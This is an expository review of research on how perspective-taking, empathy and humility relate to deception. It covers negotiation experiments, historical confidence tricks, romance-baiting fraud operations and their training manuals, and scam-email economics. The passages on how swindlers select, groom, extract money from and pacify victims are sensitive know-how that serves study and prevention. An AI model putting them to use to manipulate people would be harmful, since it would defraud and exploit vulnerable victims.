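The lessons also included some practice at influencing people. The teacher asked what one character could say or do to change what another thought, and some of the stories were about persuasion and bluffing. So the children may have learned a technique as well as a better understanding of minds. Still, they used their training to spare someone's feelings, while the children in Ding's experiment used theirs to get candy. The training was broadly similar, so the difference in aims probably came from the situation and from what the children already cared about.

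The evidence linking theory of mind to dishonesty is mixed. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* cites a finding by O'Connor and Evans that preschoolers with better theory of mind were less likely to cheat in a guessing game, but it also cites evidence that a basic understanding of what other people know predicts more cheating. Research on bullying suggests that how children treat others depends on more than understanding them. Children who bully others can take their perspective but seem to lack empathy for them, while children who defend the victims have both perspective-taking ability and empathy.

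### What perspective-taking does for negotiators

Adults already know that other people can have false beliefs, so experiments with adults usually vary how much participants think about the other person. In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (2008), Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues studied business students taking a negotiation course.

In their first study, 70 students formed 35 pairs to negotiate the sale of a gas station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they couldn't agree on price alone. But the seller would need a job after a sailing trip, and the buyer needed managers, so they could combine a low price with something else, such as a job. Twenty-four pairs reached a deal this way. Pairs were more likely to do so if the buyer had scored high on a perspective-taking questionnaire, but the seller's score made no difference.

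In the second study, 152 other students negotiated the same sale. The researchers asked some buyers to consider what the seller was thinking and what the seller wanted, and others to imagine what the seller was feeling. The rest concentrated on their own role. The pairs reached a deal 76% of the time when the buyer considered the seller's thoughts, 54% when the buyer imagined the seller's feelings, and 39% when the buyer did neither. The gap between 76% and 39% is statistically reliable, but the gap between 76% and 54% is not. Sellers were most satisfied with how they were treated when the buyer had imagined their feelings.

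In the third study, 146 students played recruiters and job candidates who had to settle eight issues for points. Bonus and vacation show why it helps to know what the other side wants. The candidate could gain up to 4,000 points from a high bonus and up to 1,600 from more days off, while the recruiter could gain up to 1,600 from a low bonus and up to 4,000 from fewer days off.

If the points rise evenly between the extremes and the two sides meet halfway on both issues, each gets 2,000 + 800 = 2,800 points. If the candidate instead takes the full bonus and gives up the extra vacation, each gets 4,000 points, 1,200 more, because each gave up what mattered less to them.

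The recruiter can also use his knowledge of how much the candidate wants the bonus to take more. He might pretend that he can hardly afford the bonus, then offer three quarters of it in return for the lowest number of vacation days. The candidate gets 3,000 points, which is still more than if they had met halfway. The recruiter gets 4,400 points (4,000 + 400).

The next table shows how many points the students earned on average across all eight issues.

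| What the recruiter thought about | Recruiter | Candidate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own role | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 |
| Candidate's feelings | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 |
| Candidate's thoughts | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 |

Compared with recruiters who thought about their own role, those who considered the candidate's thoughts raised the pair's combined score by 1,189 points and kept 705 of them. Recruiters who imagined the candidate's feelings raised it by 750, but the candidates got all of those points and another 423 from the recruiters' share. The 423-point loss could be due to chance, because results varied a lot between pairs.

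Perspective-taking therefore helped both sides in these negotiations, and the people who did it weren't asked to care about anyone. But the researchers had designed the negotiations so that both sides could gain, whereas anything a romance scammer gains, his victim loses. Galinsky and colleagues suggest that negotiators would do best to take the perspective of an opponent who already feels empathy for them. They didn't test this, but a scammer whose victim has become fond of him is in roughly that position.

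We also can't tell from the points whether anyone lied to get them. In *Will you behave ethically?*, the Program on Negotiation, a centre at Harvard Law School, describes an experiment on lying by Olekalns, Horan and Smith. Each student had one issue that was worth nothing to them, and the researchers counted it as deception when a student used that issue as a bargaining chip. Students who believed they had good alternatives to the negotiation deceived more than students who believed they had none. The experiment didn't vary perspective-taking, but a fake concession only works if the other side cares about the issue, so a negotiator who knows what the other side wants can choose a more effective one.

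### Does empathy discourage deception?

Cohen (2010), in *Moral Emotions and Unethical Bargaining*, compared empathy and perspective-taking in two correlational studies of attitudes to unethical bargaining tactics. People with more empathy were more likely to disapprove of misrepresenting facts, faking emotions, obtaining information improperly and attacking an opponent's network of contacts. People who were more inclined to take others' perspectives were no more likely to disapprove of these tactics.

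Cohen's second study also measured how prone people are to guilt. More guilt-prone people disapproved more of misrepresentation and false promises. Once Cohen took proneness to guilt into account, empathy no longer predicted disapproval of false promises. Cohen's explanation is that a false promise is a relatively private wrong, and that people avoid private wrongs because they expect to feel guilty. Empathy matters more when the harm to the other person is obvious.

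These results fit the evidence on dark traits, where manipulation was more closely associated with a lack of affective empathy than with a lack of understanding. They also suggest a trade-off for negotiators. Imagining an opponent's feelings seemed to lower the scores of Galinsky's recruiters, and caring about those feelings may also discourage negotiators from using some profitable tactics. A negotiator who considers only the opponent's thoughts avoids both disadvantages, which may be why the skill appeals to people who want to exploit others.

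But Cohen measured disapproval, and people sometimes do what they disapprove of. The personality differences in these studies may also reflect other factors, such as upbringing. Other researchers have measured both what people consider fair and what they do, and the two changed in opposite directions.

### Fairer judgments and greedier behaviour

People who share a limited resource tend to think they deserve more of it than others would give them. Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006), in *When perspective taking increases taking*, found that when people considered the others' point of view, they judged a smaller share to be fair for themselves but took more.

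The Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking* describes an experiment involving a cookie-baking contest with a limited supply of high-quality chocolate chips. Some participants considered only how many chips it would be fair for them to take. The others also considered what would be fair for the other bakers, and wrote down a fair amount for everyone. This second group set a lower fair share for themselves but then took more chips than the first group.

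When people think about their competitors, they expect them to be selfish, and they respond by being more selfish themselves. Epley and colleagues call this reactive egoism. Suppose four bakers share a bowl, and one thinks a quarter each is fair. After thinking about the other three, she expects each of them to take 30%. If she waits, only 10% will be left for her, so she takes 35% while she can. She still thinks a quarter each is fair, but she doesn't expect the others to stick to it.

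The effect was weaker when participants were cooperating. That fits the explanation, since people have less reason to expect selfishness from someone on their own side.

This is a problem for the constraint claim. The bakers realized they deserved less, but this didn't lead them to take less. A researcher who had asked them only what was fair would have concluded that perspective-taking made them less greedy.

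Considering other people can also make someone feel badly treated. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) studied group members, who often overestimated their own share of the work. Thinking about what the others had contributed reduced this bias. But members who had done a lot of the work were less satisfied afterwards, presumably because they noticed how little some of the others had done. Resentment in such cases may even be justified.

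### How competition can turn perspective-takers dishonest

In 2013 Pierce, Kilduff, Galinsky and Sivanathan reported four experiments on whether perspective-taking makes competitors dishonest as well as greedy.

The Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy* describes two studies. In one, 70 business students recalled someone they had either competed or cooperated with, and imagined negotiating with that person. Some considered how they would approach the negotiation themselves, while others imagined what tactics the other person would use. They then rated how willing they would be to use ethically questionable tactics. Among the students who had recalled a competitor, those who imagined the other person's tactics were more willing to use questionable tactics themselves. Imagining the other person's tactics made no difference among those who had recalled a cooperative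 partner.

Another experiment measured lying in an online game in which adults decided how many points to contribute to a shared pool. They believed they had a real partner, but the researchers simulated the partner's responses to seem either cooperative or competitive. Some participants first imagined how much the partner would contribute and why, while others considered their own intentions. According to the Program on Negotiation, 91 of the 358 participants lied to the partner about how many points they had received. When the partner seemed competitive, those who took the partner's perspective were much more likely to lie than those who focused on their own plans.

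The last of these experiments gave people a chance to cheat the researchers instead. After the exercise about competitors and partners, 233 business students had four minutes to solve four anagrams, and then reported how many they had solved. Only two of the anagrams, one of which was CRKO, had solutions, so anyone who reported solving more than two wasn't telling the truth. Students who had taken a competitor's perspective exaggerated more often than those who had taken a cooperative partner's.

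Pierce and colleagues explain these results as self-protection. In a competition, considering the other side draws attention to conflicting interests and to what the other person might do, so people cheat partly to avoid being cheated. A simple example shows how this could affect a fairly decent person. Suppose a negotiator earns 10 points if both sides are honest but only 2 if he is honest and the other side cheats. If he cheats, he earns 12 points against an honest opponent and 6 against another cheat. Cheating also makes him feel guilty, which costs him the equivalent of 3 points. If p is the chance that the opponent cheats, then on average:

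- honesty is worth 10(1 - p) + 2p = 10 - 8p
- cheating is worth 12(1 - p) + 6p - 3 = 9 - 6p

He does better by cheating whenever p is above 0.5. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that the opponent will cheat, honesty is worth 7.6 points and cheating 7.2. If thinking about the opponent raises his estimate to 60%, honesty is worth 5.2 and cheating 5.4. His conscience is just as strong as before, but he now expects to lose more points through honesty than through guilt.

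In bargaining experiments with made-up numbers, people who lie still tend to feel guilty and enjoy the negotiation less, even when nobody finds out.

If self-protection is the whole explanation, perspective-taking changes people's behaviour without changing their aims. But the anagram result doesn't fit as well, because exaggerating a score to the researchers doesn't protect anyone from a competitor. Perhaps thinking about a rival's dirty tricks makes cheating seem more normal for a while. If so, the exercise may briefly affect what people are willing to do as well as what they expect from others.

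The first experiment also has a simpler explanation. The students were asked to consider only the tactics their competitor would use, not that person's hopes or worries. Someone who has just imagined a rival lying about a competing offer has that trick fresh in mind. Thinking about what a dishonest deal would do to the rival's family might have had a different effect.

Pierce and colleagues say that perspective-taking amplifies relationships, making cooperation kinder and competition nastier. This is close to the amplifier claim, but the amplified motive comes from the situation rather than from people's Machiavellian attitudes, as it did in the study by Côté and colleagues. The first experiment supports only half of Pierce and colleagues' idea, because taking a cooperative partner's perspective didn't make students any less willing to use questionable tactics. They may have been fairly unwilling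 already, leaving little room for improvement.

### Negotiators with dark traits

Self-protection also can't explain much about people who feel no guilt. If the negotiator in the example felt none, cheating would be worth 12 - 6p, which is more than 10 - 8p whatever he expects the opponent to do, so he would cheat even an opponent he trusted completely. Perspective-taking could help him only by showing him how to cheat more successfully.

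Most of the adults in these experiments were business students or other volunteers, and the researchers didn't select them for dark traits. In 2016, Crossley, Woodworth, Black and Hare studied those traits. They had more than 200 Canadian students bargain over concert tickets, some face to face and others by computer. Students with higher dark triad scores did better face to face than by computer.

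This could mean that they read the other person's face and adjusted their approach, which they couldn't do through a screen. But meeting face to face also lets people use charm or pressure, and neither requires much insight. Comparing the settings doesn't show which explanation is right. It does suggest that a manipulative negotiator's success depends on the kind of contact he has with the target, and the result fits the popular image of the manipulator better than the test scores do.

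### Do people guess right when they imagine another's view?

A negotiator who cheats to protect himself is making a mistake if his opponent was going to be honest. Whether the threat he sees is real or imagined depends on how accurately he has taken his opponent's perspective.

In 2018, Eyal, Steffel and Epley published 25 experiments testing whether taking another person's perspective helps people judge such things as emotions in faces, whether a smile is genuine, and what their spouse would like to do. Most people expected it to help. It didn't do so consistently, and if anything it made people slightly less accurate, though it sometimes made them more confident. Participants did become less likely to assume that others thought as they did, but their new assumptions were no more accurate. In the final experiment, talking to the other person improved accuracy, but imagining that person's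 perspective did not. Behavioral Scientist's *Be Mindwise*, an article about a book by Epley, calls the first approach "perspective getting" and the second "perspective taking".

By contrast, Galinsky found that the same sort of instruction led to better deals, but the students in that work negotiated with each other in person and could ask questions. The buyer couldn't have guessed from the price of a gas station that the seller would need a job after a sailing trip. Galinsky and colleagues note that a deal depends on the buyer drawing out this kind of information and seeing its value. The instruction may have worked because it made buyers curious enough to ask.

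In the experiments on dishonesty, people had much less chance to correct a wrong guess. Pierce's business students imagined a negotiation that never took place, and the partner in the online game was a simulation. Anyone who started with a cynical view of the other person could not find out that it was wrong. This might help explain why perspective-taking was useful in one set of experiments and harmful in the other, although the experiments differed in many other ways, including how much both sides could gain from being open.

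The adult experiments can tell us only a limited amount about skill. Ding's training made children better at reasoning about other people's beliefs. A one-paragraph instruction to consider an opponent's point of view changes what adults pay attention to, but may not make them any better at understanding people. The bakers and the business students show what can happen when people think harder about their rivals, but understanding those rivals better might have a different effect. If the bakers had known that the others would take only a fair share, they would have had less reason to take extra.

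Asking others about their views might make wary but decent people more honest, because the answers can correct their suspicions. It wouldn't have the same effect on someone who planned to cheat from the start. He can ask friendly questions too, and he will learn from the answers what his victim wants to hear.

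## How much does a con artist need to understand the victim?

The confidence tricks of early twentieth-century America could last for weeks and take everything a victim owned. Maurer (1940), a linguist who studied criminal slang, wrote the classic account, *The Big Con*. He broke the tricks down into ten steps, from finding a wealthy victim to keeping the police away, and credited the men who ran them with "a superb knowledge of human nature". They needed some of this knowledge, but perhaps less than their reputation suggests.

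### A fixed horse race

One of these tricks, the wire, relied on race results reaching betting offices by telegraph. adiamond.me's *The Big Con* (2023), a summary of Maurer's book, describes how a well-spoken man called the roper got talking to travellers on trains and ships. He was looking for a victim, or mark, who had plenty of money and was willing to make more dishonestly.

He could find out about the money by asking. *Ace of Spades* describes a similar swindle with stocks, in which the roper asked a stranger about a local street, then whether he knew anyone in town, and then what he did for a living. Dishonesty is harder to ask about, but instead of judging it from the man's face, the roper could mention a crooked scheme and see whether the man was interested.

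The roper then introduced the mark to the inside man, who claimed to be a disgruntled telegraph employee. He offered to delay the race results for a few minutes so that the mark could bet on a horse that had already won. Here the swindlers had to know what the mark would believe. An employee with a grudge is a familiar figure, and the betting office looked real, although everyone in it worked for the swindlers.

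The mark then made his first small gain, which con men called the convincer. He might bet $100 and win $500 within minutes. He also saw other gamblers apparently winning thousands, which made his own winnings look small. The con men had to know that he would take the cash as proof of the story and want more.

The con artists then worked out how much money the victim could raise and sent him home to get it. This was probably the hardest test of their judgment of him, because he might be away for weeks and could talk to his wife or his banker. They had to be confident that he would stay hopeful while he was away. It helped that the plan involved cheating a bookmaker, which he could hardly discuss with a banker.

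When the mark came back, he bet everything and lost it through an apparent misunderstanding about which horse to back. The roper and the inside man blamed each other, and often the inside man pretended to shoot the roper dead, using blanks and chicken blood. The mark then worried more about a murder charge than about his savings.

Most of what the swindlers knew would have applied to almost any greedy traveller, but the inside man needed to know more. In a later version of his book, excerpted in biblio-excerptise's *The American Confidence Man*, Maurer compares the trick to a rehearsed play in which the minor actors learn their lines, while the inside man improvises and must keep the mark under control for days or weeks.

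### Calming the victim

Some marks threatened to go to the police, so one of the swindlers might stay behind to console them. Con men called this cooling the mark out. The sociologist Goffman (1952), in *On Cooling the Mark Out*, argues that a mark is angry about more than the money. He committed himself to the idea that he was shrewd when he joined what looked like a sure thing, and then he found out that he was just another easy victim. The cooler has to offer him a more bearable way of seeing himself.

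Cooling the mark out requires a fairly exact understanding of shame. The cooler has to know what the man thought of himself before the loss, and must already have befriended him to have a reason to stay around. If it works, the mark goes home and tells nobody, which at least hides his failure from other people. Con men and police officials told Maurer that about 90% of victims never complained. Besides psychology, the swindlers relied on bribing the local police and on not swindling local residents, whose complaints would have been harder to ignore.

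Goffman also writes that a cooler can't help feeling guilt and concern if a victim falls apart in front of him. He says con men protect themselves by telling themselves that the mark is a fool who wanted illegal gains and wasn't decent enough to admit it. This gives the constraint claim some support, since it suggests that seeing a victim suffer troubles a swindler, but it also suggests that swindlers can talk themselves out of that feeling. Goffman's essay is theoretical, though, and he doesn't measure anyone's guilt.

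Maurer repeats the con men's maxim, "You can't cheat an honest man", as a fact about victims. The maxim sounds a lot like the excuse Goffman describes. Romance fraud shows the maxim is false, because most of its victims are looking for a partner and don't want to cheat anyone.

### The same stages in romance fraud

Whitty (2013), in *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, interviewed 20 people whom criminals had deceived with fake online relationships. Sixteen of them had lost money, between £300 and £240,000. She divided the fraud into seven stages:

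1. The victim hopes to find an ideal partner.
2. The criminal presents a profile that seems to fit.
3. The criminal builds trust, often through daily messages.
4. The criminal asks for money, either a little at first or a lot in a sudden crisis.
5. The requests continue.
6. In a few cases, the criminal sexually abuses the victim by webcam.
7. The criminal, or another one, defrauds the victim again.

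The early stages of a romance scam resemble the wire, but the victim hopes for love, and the early reward is affection. The criminal may not need to guess much about the victim. In one woman's account, he asked what she wanted to do with her life, and she said she wanted to live in France. He asked how much money she had, and she told him. He then said he would like to marry her and put in the same amount. After about a month of such conversations, he invented an emergency, and she sent more than £90,000 over a weekend.

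Online fraud ends differently. Goffman says a restaurant has to pacify its angry customers because it can't leave town, while con men can. An online fraudster is even harder to find, so he has less need to calm his victims and can try to defraud them again instead. Some of Whitty's interviewees heard from a supposed police officer who offered to return their money for a fee. Others heard from the criminal himself, who admitted the fraud but said he had fallen in love with them. This confession may work on the same shame that the cooler dealt with, since victims who believe they were loved can feel less foolish.

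Skill at building trust seems to matter. One man broke off contact with a new acquaintance, supposedly in Nigeria, who asked for money after two weeks. When interviewed, he still believed in another fake partner, who had waited more than a year before asking. Whitty concludes that more skilful criminals are more likely to deceive their victims, although the second criminal may only have been more patient.

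### Understanding from a manual

Fraud of this kind has since become an industry. In romance-baiting, criminals befriend or romance a victim, then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. *Anansi* (2026) cites an FBI figure of more than $5.8 billion in losses to such schemes in 2024. *Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer, 2026) cites an estimate of $75.3 billion worldwide since January 2020 and an average loss of $155,117 per victim. Researchers have to estimate such totals, for example by tracing cryptocurrency accounts, because many victims are too ashamed to report the fraud.

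Asyalı and colleagues studied 26 manuals that criminals use to train their staff. Nearly all the manuals that cover the whole fraud list the same five facts to collect about each target: age, occupation, marital status, home ownership and vehicles. The worker then adapts a ready-made character, usually rich but modest, who can be single, divorced or widowed depending on the target. If a target doesn't respond to romance, the worker talks about children and family life instead. One manual refers to Maslow's hierarchy of needs, a psychological theory of what motivates people.

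The worker doesn't have to figure out what a lonely divorced person might want, because somebody else already has. The manuals show what trainers teach, but not how well it works. Nobody knows exactly who wrote them.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people from inside the compounds where many of these frauds take place. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust. Once a victim trusted a worker, the worker had to hand the conversation to senior staff, who took the money. One former worker said they could just copy and paste the scripts, although the trainers also taught them about a personality test and about giving targets "emotional value". Gressel and colleagues conclude that training makes the operation depend less on individual social skills, and that language models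 could take over most of the scripted work.

According to *Cyber Slavery Infrastructures* (2025), workers in such compounds train for ten days and then have to contact at least 50 new targets a day. Even a 12-hour day would leave only about 14 minutes for each new target, and less once existing conversations are included, which is too little time to get to know them.

This way of working complicates the constraint claim. A worker who understands a victim might pity her, but he doesn't decide to take her savings. The managers who set the operation's aims may never have spoken to her before she is ready to pay. The worker also may not be free to act on his pity. Many of these workers have been trafficked and face violence if they miss their quotas. In *Characterizing Scam-Driven Human Trafficking Across Chinese Borders and Online Community Responses* (2026), a survivor describes bare wooden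 beds and cameras in the toilets and showers.

The manuals also strengthen the amplifier claim. In the toy model, which multiplies skill by motive, people could use only their own skill. A manual lets thousands of people use its writer's insight, so one perceptive person can increase the harm done by many who aren't perceptive.

A scammer can seem to understand a victim without realizing that the victim is a chatbot. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that poses as a potential victim so that researchers can study how scammers work. One attentive scammer spent much of a 28-day conversation courting the chatbot, which was posing as "Jason", a 53-year-old software engineer. When Jason said that he tried to be in bed by 23:00, the scammer claimed to go to bed at about 23:30. When Jason didn't install a fake trading app, the scammer wrote, "I'm very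 worried about you".

### Letting the victims choose themselves

Many fraudulent emails tell an absurd story about a fortune stuck in Nigeria. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) argues that the absurdity helps swindlers, who can't tell in advance which readers are gullible. Sending emails costs almost nothing, but dealing with the replies takes time. An absurd story puts off most people who would have become suspicious later, so it produces few false positives, Herley's term for targets who take up the swindler's time but pay nothing.

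In a made-up example, a swindler writes to 100,000 people, 100 of whom he could persuade to pay him $2,000 each. Each reply costs him $40 in time and effort, whether or not the person pays.

| | Believable email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from people who pay (true positives) | 80 | 50 |
| Replies from people who don't pay (false positives) | 5,000 | 200 |
| Income | $160,000 | $100,000 |
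| Cost of dealing with replies | $203,200 | $10,000 |
| Profit or loss | -$43,200 | $90,000 |

The believable email brings in 30 more victims but also 4,830 more replies, or 161 for each extra victim. At $40 a reply, each extra victim costs the swindler $6,440 and pays him $2,000. He does better with the absurd email, even though it misses half the people who would have paid.

This result depends on victims being rare. If 1,000 of the 100,000 people could be persuaded, and they replied at the same rates, the believable email would make about $1.37 million and the absurd one about $970,000. The believable email is also the better choice if each victim pays more than $6,440, even when victims are rare.

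That may be why romance-baiting often begins with an ordinary message, such as a text to a wrong number. The victims lose far more, and forced labour makes the conversations cheap. The workers still select their targets, but by asking about money and family in the first few conversations and dropping anyone who looks unpromising.

flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley's argument is close to a tautology, like saying that you can catch some fish with a worm because some fish bite worms. But Herley's argument is mainly about the fish that nibble and get away, because they waste the swindler's time. Another criticism in the same article is more convincing. It is that victims stay confident that they can handle the situation, even when friends, family and banks warn them. Most of Whitty's interviewees had also dismissed a warning from a friend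 or relative. If this is typical, swindlers partly select people who are too sure of their own judgment, which is a lack of intellectual humility in the victim.

Herley's model doesn't show that swindlers reason this way. They may keep sending whatever email has made money before, without knowing why it works. British police told Whitty that criminals also sell each other lists of previous victims, and using such a list takes even less insight. One of her interviewees had fallen for romance scams more than 40 times.

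A swindler therefore needs to know something about people, but he can get much of that knowledge from a script, from the victim's answers, or from the fact that the victim replied at all. Understanding the particular victim probably matters most when the stakes are high and the victim begins to have doubts, as it did for Maurer's inside man.

### Why famous swindlers are poor evidence

Much of what people believe about con artists comes from the successful ones. Maurer explained that he identified the "good professionals" and asked for their help. He also changed some details to protect people, and sometimes attributed an episode to someone who wasn't involved. He asked in his will for his archive to be destroyed, so nobody can check his account against it. Joseph "Yellow Kid" Weil told his story to a journalist in *The Autobiography of America's Master Swindler* (Weil and Brannon, 1948),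 but he had lied for a living and could sell more books by presenting himself as skilled rather than lucky.

Some ropers would succeed repeatedly by luck alone. Suppose that 1,000 ropers with no insight into their victims each approach 20 strangers, with a 5% chance of success each time. On average a roper succeeds once, and about 360 never succeed, but about 16 succeed at least four times. A writer who interviewed only those 16 would hear each man explain how to read people, and the men might sincerely believe their explanations.

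According to the summary of Maurer's book, the mark "invariably" returned with his savings, but stories about marks who talked to their wives and stayed at home were probably told less often. Con men could be poor judges of their own weaknesses too. Those Maurer interviewed said other con men were easy to swindle, usually through gambling.

Frank Norfleet became famous because con men misread him. According to Penguin Random House, which published Amy Reading's book about him, he lost two fortunes to swindlers and then set out to catch the five men responsible. He travelled the country posing as a naive rural man, and con men repeatedly believed him. The original swindlers had failed to pacify him after taking his money, and others then failed to notice that he was acting. One problem with this story is that Norfleet told it himself in a memoir. In The Christian Science Monitor's *A victim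 turns the tables on con men*, Reading says that he came to see all storytelling as a kind of swindle.

Research on modern fraud has different gaps. *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?* (Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues) reviewed research from 2000 to 2021 and found only eight studies that focused on offenders. Five of those used publicly available online material, and the other three used data from West Africa. Whitty spoke only to victims, who can describe what a criminal wrote but not what he understood. Spokoyny and colleagues knew of no collection of complete scam conversations. Such a collection would show how often a scammer guesses wrong.

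Researchers could test whether swindlers are unusually perceptive by giving convicted fraudsters the theory-of-mind tasks already used with people with psychopathic traits, then comparing each fraudster's score with how much they stole. The sample would include only people who got caught, though, so it might miss the most perceptive swindlers.

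## Can humility serve a harmful aim?

The con men who mistook Frank Norfleet for a naive countryman might have escaped him if they had doubted their first impression. Such doubt is held humility, meaning humility that a person really has, even if he hides it. A swindler who says "I'm no expert" about an investment he invented only displays humility.

Being humble can help someone improve a harmful plan, and showing humility can make other people more willing to go along with it. Researchers have mostly studied both in people who mean no harm, so much of the evidence is indirect.

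### Doubting a first impression

Suppose a swindler meets a stranger, thinks she is lonely and prepares a romantic story. He will make $10,000 if he is right about her and nothing if he is wrong. He could instead spend a week asking about her life, which would cost him $1,500 but show him which story will work. He feels 90% sure of his first impression, although his first impressions are right only 60% of the time.

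- If he trusts his feeling, he expects $9,000 from acting at once and $8,500 from asking first. He acts at once, and on average he makes $6,000.
- If he knows how often he is wrong, he expects $6,000 from acting at once and $8,500 from asking first, so he asks.

Knowing his limits raises the swindler's average profit by about 42% and his victims' average loss from $6,000 to $10,000. A doctor who feels 90% sure of a diagnosis but is right 60% of the time should order a test for the same reason. The advantage depends on the price of checking, because if a week of questions cost more than $4,000, even the humbler swindler would act at once.

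Humility also helps a wrongdoer after his plan has begun. A man who expects to make mistakes may notice that his victim has stopped replying at her usual hour and wonder what he said wrong. He may even give up because he realizes he can't tell whether she has talked to her brother. That would spare her, but his aim would be the same, and he would look for an easier victim.

All this assumes that people who call themselves humble know their limits better, and the evidence for that is mixed. Bowes describes studies that asked people which terms they recognized from a list that mixed real ones, such as the Gettysburg Address, with invented ones, such as the Mississippi Purchase. People with more intellectual humility were better at telling them apart. In another study, people with more humility estimated their own performance on intelligence tests more accurately. But in her own sample, Bowes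 found little consistent evidence that people low in humility overrate their abilities.

### Humility and reading other people's feelings

A manipulator would gain more from humility if it also helped him read people. Lehmann, Genzer and colleagues (2025), in *Intellectual Humility Predicts Empathic Accuracy and Empathic Resilience*, tested this in three preregistered studies, publishing their plans before collecting the data. The 533 participants were Jewish Israelis, mostly students, who watched videos of Jewish and Palestinian Israeli women telling emotional stories from their own lives.

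Participants moved a slider to show how good or bad they thought the woman felt at each moment. Afterwards they rated how strongly she had felt eight emotions, such as anger and pride. The women had already rated their own feelings, so the researchers could score both sets of guesses for accuracy. The two scores were almost unrelated, and humility correlated with a different one in each study. In the first study, with 212 people, one of the two humility questionnaires, a long one, correlated at 0.17 with accuracy about the eight emotions, but neither questionnaire predicted accuracy on the slider. In the second, with 112 people, humility correlated at 0.28 with accuracy on the slider and at -0.08 with accuracy about the eight emotions. When Lehmann and colleagues combined all their results, they found a weak positive link between humility and accuracy.

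The first study also suggested that humility helped mainly with the Palestinian women, whose lives the participants probably knew less about. The other two studies didn't replicate this result.

In the third study, the researchers randomly assigned 209 students to exercises that encouraged either humility or certainty, such as reading about one of these as a desirable skill at work. The humility group then rated themselves as humbler, by about half a standard deviation, but didn't read the women's feelings any better than the certainty group.

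Lehmann and colleagues did find an indirect effect. The exercise raised self-rated humility, and people who rated themselves as humbler were slightly more accurate on the slider (a correlation of 0.15). Multiplying the two steps gives an effect of about 0.02 on a scale where 1 would be very large. But the second step is only a correlation, because the researchers assigned people to an exercise, not to a level of humility. Attentive students may have taken the exercise more seriously and watched the videos more closely. The experiment therefore gives very weak evidence that becoming humbler makes people better at reading feelings.

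The researchers also asked participants how they felt after each story. Humbler people showed a larger gap between concern for the woman, such as compassion, and their own distress, such as feeling upset. Lehmann and colleagues call this empathic resilience. The gap was only marginally significant in the third study, and its source varied between studies. On the long questionnaire in the first study, humbler people reported less concern as well as less distress.

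Reading people accurately without becoming upset would help a nurse stay with a frightened patient. It would also help a con man console a victim he has just ruined, because such men, according to Goffman, have to protect themselves from what they see. The two differ in their concern for the other person. If humility reliably increased that concern, it would give the con man a reason to stop, but these studies don't show that it does.

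The study didn't test exploitation, because participants watched recordings of strangers from whom they had nothing to gain. Studying negotiations would come closer to testing it. *Intellectually humble people show heightened empathic accuracy and emotional resilience* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Lehmann is now studying humility in teams whose work includes negotiating.

### A violent organisation that admitted its mistakes

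Groups can also learn from their errors, whatever their aims. In *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), the research institute RAND compared how five violent groups learned. One was the Provisional IRA, which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland and killed about 1,700 people over three decades.

In December 1977 Irish police arrested the Provisional IRA's chief of staff, Séamus Twomey, and found an internal report on why the organisation was doing badly. Too many members were breaking under interrogation, and the report attributed this to the organisation's failure to prepare them. It also criticised the old structure of brigades and battalions, which the British knew well, and proposed small cells. The leaders carried out much of this reorganisation, and the campaign continued, with interruptions, until 1997.

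The report admitted the organisation's weaknesses but took the violence itself for granted, so the humility behind it apparently extended only to how to fight. Even on practical matters, the leaders who had redesigned everything else seem to have trusted the unit that hunted for informers, where the British army had an agent, known as Stakeknife, for years.

Many historians think the leaders ended the campaign partly because they accepted that they couldn't win by force. If so, the same awareness of their limits that had helped them go on killing later helped persuade them to stop. They still wanted a united Ireland, as many peaceful people do, but they changed how they pursued it.

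A humble leader can also make a group humbler. Hekman, a management researcher at the University of Colorado, reports on 607 people in 161 teams, about half of them in laboratories and half in real organisations. When leaders behaved humbly, members copied them, and the team focused more on achieving its full potential and performed better. These were ordinary teams, but the explanation doesn't depend on a team's aims, so a gang whose leader admits mistakes might improve in the same way.

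### Does admitting doubt win trust?

For *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2025) ran several experiments using fictional scientists. In one, 317 people read about Susan Moore, who was developing treatments for long COVID. One group read a colleague's remark that she wasn't afraid to admit when she didn't yet know something. Another read that she wasn't afraid to assert what she knew, and a third read neither remark.

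Trust in Moore averaged 6.43 on a seven-point scale after the humble description, 5.62 after the arrogant one and 6.17 in a neutral version with neither. The gap between the humble and neutral versions could be due to chance, so seeming arrogant mattered more than seeming humble. In a similar experiment about a psychologist, trust was higher after the humble description (6.46) than after the neutral one (5.98). In an experiment about a climate scientist, 36% of readers asked for information about a plant-rich diet when the scientist seemed humble, compared with 21% when she seemed arrogant.

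None of these scientists existed, so people were responding only to a few sentences about them. A dishonest adviser could get someone to say the same things about him. The wire con worked somewhat like this, with one swindler introducing the victim to another.

People who express humility themselves may gain less from it. In the last experiment, 679 people read an interview in which a scientist discussed the benefits of taking a break from social media.

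| What the scientist expressed | Trust in the scientist | Belief in the research |
|---|---|---|
| No particular humility | 6.05 | 5.39 |
| Personal humility, such as having changed their mind | 6.17 | 5.32 |
| Limits of the methods | 6.15 | 5.02 |
| Limits of the results | 6.28 | 4.89 |

The differences in trust could be due to chance, perhaps because everyone already trusted the scientist. But people believed the research less when the scientist explained the limits of its methods or results. Personal humility made the scientist seem humbler without reducing belief in the research. A deceiver can therefore admit an old mistake to seem humble while hiding the weaknesses in his claim, which his listener most needs to know.

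Other research suggests that admitting uncertainty has little effect on trust. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect, and 23 of the studies found none individually. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) covered 43 articles and found that communicating uncertainty about what is known made a message very slightly more credible. A random person who was told about the uncertainty would find the message more credible than a random person who wasn't about 52.5% of the time. Reporting that experts disagree made messages slightly less credible.

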